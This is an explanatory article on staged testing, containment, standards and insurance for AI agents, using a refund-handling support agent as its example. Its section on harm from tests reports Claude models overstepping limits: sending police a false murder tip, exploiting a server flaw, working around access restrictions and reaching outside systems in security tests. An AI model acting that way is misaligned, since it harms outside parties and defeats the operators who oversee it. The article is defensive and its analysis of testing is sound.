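| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
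|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Misread rules and wrong amounts | How customers respond to the agent |
| Trial in a copy of the system | Harmful tool calls, including those caused by planted text | Differences between the copy and the live system |
| Running alongside staff without acting | Errors on current requests, including kinds nobody thought to test | The effects of the agent's own actions |
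| Acting with approval | Errors that staff correct before money moves | Errors that staff approve |
| Acting with sampled review | Real losses and gradual changes | Rare errors and most of those outside the sample |

For a replay, the shop might take 2,000 old refund requests and compare the agent's decisions with those of its staff. It must show the agent each record as it stood at the time. Otherwise the order will already show a refund, and the agent will refuse requests it should approve. When the agent and the clerk disagree, someone has to check which was right, since clerks make mistakes too. The shop should also run each case several times, as for pass^k. A replay can't answer new questions, so if the agent asks for a photograph that the clerk never requested, the old conversation won't contain one.

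The shop can test the agent in a copy of the system, where its tool calls can change the database. The shop can plant instructions in a delivery note, or make the imitation payment service fail to return a reply to see whether the agent refunds the parcel twice. The copy needs its own credentials, which the live system must reject. The copy won't reproduce faults that the shop didn't know about, and simulated customers may be less confused or persistent than real ones.

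In the next check, which engineers call shadow mode, the agent reads live requests and drafts a decision on each, while staff decide without seeing its drafts. Staff who saw the drafts might follow them, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. The agent is still reading strangers' text alongside private records, so the operator has to remove every tool that could send data out. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened after the agent's decision. For example, if the agent would have refused a refund that the clerk paid, the operator doesn't learn how the customer would have argued back.

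Once the agent acts with approval, staff confirm each refund before it takes effect. Their corrections will undercount the agent's errors, because people approve by habit. The shop can estimate how many errors staff miss by adding some deliberately wrong requests, which the software blocks even if a clerk approves them. Suppose staff catch 30 of 50 such requests and also correct 12 of the agent's own mistakes. They are catching about 60%, so the agent probably made about 20 mistakes. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

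With sampled review, the agent issues refunds on its own and staff check some of them afterwards. If 0.5% of refunds are wrong and staff check 200 a month, they will find no errors in more than a third of months. If they check 2,000, they will find about ten errors, which is consistent with a true error rate between about 0.24% and 0.92%.

Two teams in the Berkeley study reduce this work by having a language model score its confidence in each response. Low-scoring responses go to an expert. Staff also check a random share of the high-scoring ones, because the model can give a wrong answer a high score.

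The shop should decide in advance what result would let the agent move to the next stage. Utah's agreement with Doctronic did not specify one. The shop can also move each tool separately, so order look-ups might need only sampled review while every change of address still needs approval. A run without errors only puts an upper bound on the error rate, as in Utah's pilot, so some tools may always need some human review.

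### Average losses and worst cases

Suppose the support agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, 0.5% of them are wrong, each wrong refund costs $40, and the shop recovers half the money. Its expected monthly loss is

10,000 × 0.005 × $40 × 0.5 = $1,000

If an agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and an average of 50 are wrong, at $20 each, the shop loses about $1,000 a month, or ten cents per refund issued. If the errors are independent, the monthly number will usually fall between 36 and 64, for a loss of $720 to $1,280, which the shop can budget for. Reviewing every refund would waste money. At one minute per refund and $20 an hour, it would cost about $3,300 a month and prevent at most $1,000 in losses on average.

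The estimate leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses and the staff time spent recovering money. It also assumes the error rate stays the same. If a dishonest customer finds wording that fools the agent and shares it, the rate could rise from 0.5% to 10%, and the monthly loss to $20,000. So the shop still needs caps on the size and daily number of refunds.

Now suppose another company has an operations agent that does 500 jobs a month. Each job has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the company's database, which would cost $2 million. The expected loss is

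500 × 0.000001 × $2,000,000 = $1,000

The average monthly loss is the same as for the refunds, but the risk is very different. The shop loses a little every month and can cover that from sales. The other company will almost certainly lose nothing for years, but then it may lose enough in one afternoon to go out of business.

The company also cannot establish the one-in-a-million figure. By the rule of three, it would need about 3 million jobs without a deletion to show the rate is that low, which would take 500 years. After 1,000 trial jobs without a deletion, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $3 million a month. That range is too wide to help the company decide whether to release the agent.

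An operator can limit the worst case without knowing the agent's error rate by adding the safeguards that PocketOS lacked, such as a token with narrower permissions, delayed deletion and a nightly backup stored elsewhere. The worst outcome might then be the loss of a day's data and a few hours of service. If the agent's job includes deleting old databases, a person will have to approve each deletion, and the work will take longer.

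For each tool, the operator needs to estimate the largest loss the agent could cause in a single call and in a single day. If the business could absorb both, it can manage the tool by its average loss. This calculation doesn't work well for harm to a patient, because a refund or backup can't reverse that harm.

### When to test again

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested. In the Berkeley study, some teams found that a newer model broke agents they had built around an older model's behavior, and they kept the old model running beside the new one. A more capable model may still misinterpret an instruction that the older one happened to follow as the operator intended. Operators should keep the agent on an exact model version where the provider allows it, and repeat the replay before switching.

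A change to the prompt can be just as disruptive. If the shop adds "be generous to loyal customers", the agent may start refunding parcels that arrived on time. Replaying past requests with the new prompt can catch this with little effort.

Before release, the operator has to check a new tool in combination with the tools the agent already has. An agent that reads complaints and order histories can't send either to a stranger until someone gives it an email tool. Testing the email tool alone would show only that it sends emails correctly, so the trial in a copy of the production system should include the agent's other tools and some text planted to misdirect the agent.

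New data sources, such as the courier's delivery notes, need the same treatment if outsiders can write to them. The operator may need to limit the agent's permissions again, even if it performed well before.

An agent can change without the operator's involvement, for example when a provider retires a model or a software company adds commands to a connector the agent already uses. Running a small, fixed set of cases every week can reveal changes in behaviour that nobody announced. After any important change, the agent should again need approval for a while, at least for actions the operator can't reverse.

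### Harm from the tests themselves

Tests can harm people outside the company that runs them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted the page's form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

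Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms. Whoever wrote them probably didn't expect a form where an ordinary submission could mislead a murder investigation.

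A technical limit wouldn't have depended on that foresight. Anthropic could have run the test on copies of websites, where submitted forms don't reach the real site, or used a browser that could load pages but not submit anything. Copies take work to build and behave less like the real web, and the restricted browser can't be used to test whether an agent fills in forms correctly.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the submission. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The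 police called the delay "unacceptable". A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control had prevented the harm, since without it detectives might have spent two months looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's report of 9 October. In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. The PocketOS agent responded similarly to a credential mismatch.

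The report can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of test records reviewed. Anthropic was also reviewing its own product and had not yet finished.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Rijo reports that its new tools blocked every case described in the report. That test replayed past cases, so it can't show how the tools will handle a new workaround. Keeping the internet off in the meantime is safer, although the company loses some realistic tests.

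An evaluation can also have internet access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases, all more serious, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error left the test environment connected.

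Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access. It found the fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. An operator can avoid much of this searching by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each test. If the attempt succeeds, the test shouldn't start.

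The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. The 21% rate doesn't carry over to a support agent, because the institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

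Detecting problems during the test also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Someone would learn of the problem within minutes rather than months, but only if the classifier detects it.

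The shop can contain a test fairly easily. The copy should hold invented customer records, connect to an imitation payment service, and send email only to addresses the shop owns. Its network should block all other connections, so that the agent can't reach a real customer or a police website even if the prompt doesn't forbid it.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

An operator that tests its own agent has an interest in a good result. Outside standards could help customers, insurers and regulators decide whether to trust the agent. So far, government frameworks mostly offer advice.

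Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four recommendations for organisations: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable users to act responsibly.

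For the support agent, limiting risk in advance could mean the $100 cap on refunds, and accountability could mean a named manager who answers for the agent's decisions. Setting the limits first makes sense because the shop doesn't yet know how well the agent will behave.

Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company can therefore follow the framework closely and still owe damages. Singapore updated the framework four months after introducing it, on 20 May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records.

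According to ExecutiveGov, the AI Agent Standards Initiative at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prioritizes industry-led standards, openly developed protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. The identity research could make it easier to give agents their own, narrower credentials, as some banks are doing.

The initiative launched without a test that operators had to pass, and NIST planned to issue guidance later. The law firm Pillsbury lists agent testing methods among the initiative's themes and suggests that the results may influence what large buyers demand and what supervisors expect in regulated industries. Voluntary guidance has gained influence this way before, since many organisations already base their AI policies on NIST's risk management framework.

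Nobody appears to have published evidence that either effort reduces harm. A useful study would compare losses at companies that follow the guidance with losses at similar companies that don't. This comparison could still mislead, because careful companies are more likely to follow voluntary guidance and would probably have had fewer incidents anyway.

### Certification and insurance

Companies can have their agents certified against AIUC-1, a standard from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The standard has 50 requirements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). BSI, a standards body, audits the organisation's governance, policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the agent also undergoes quarterly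 adversarial tests, which try to make it misbehave.

This certification goes further than the government frameworks because an outsider tries to break the agent and the tests are repeated every quarter. But a shop might change its prompt every week and add two tools between tests. Its certificate would then be based on tests of an older version of the agent. A buyer should ask which version the testers attacked and which live permissions it had.

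The clearest evidence that certification changes anything comes from ElevenLabs, a vendor of voice agent software. *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment* describes a property enquiries agent that was certified in four weeks, after extra testing and work to strengthen its defences. ElevenLabs also says that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements, though a platform's safeguards can't correct a payment key that permits too much. This is the vendor's own account, and it reports improvements to the agent but doesn't show whether losses fell afterwards.

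AIUC's founders argue that insurance will make such standards effective. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to car safety, where independent bodies rather than manufacturers run the crash tests. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how often they happen and to charge careless operators more. Several years of claims could also show which controls work, which today's incident reports are too scattered to reveal.

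The comparison is weakened because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, while the company seeking certification chooses its own auditor. Strict tests would reduce claims but could drive customers away. Traditional insurers back the policies and have reason to insist on strict tests if they bear much of the cost of claims. Published figures on failure rates and claims would let outsiders judge the effect of these incentives, but none seem to have appeared.

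In February 2026, AIUC issued ElevenLabs what it describes as the first insurance policy for an AI agent. It covers financial loss caused by hallucinations (false statements the model makes up) and data leaks. An operator considering a similar policy needs to check which of its own risks the policy would cover. A deleted database may not count as a leak, and a refund to a customer who lied about a parcel may not count as a hallucination, because the agent followed the rules and the customer supplied the false statement.

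Insurance suits losses that are rare, large and measurable in money, because the average loss is least useful to a single operator in those cases. It can weaken containment if a company relaxes its limits because someone else will pay, so an insurer should leave part of each loss with the operator and require specific controls. A payout might keep a company like PocketOS in business, but the rental firms would still need a recent backup to know who had booked a car.
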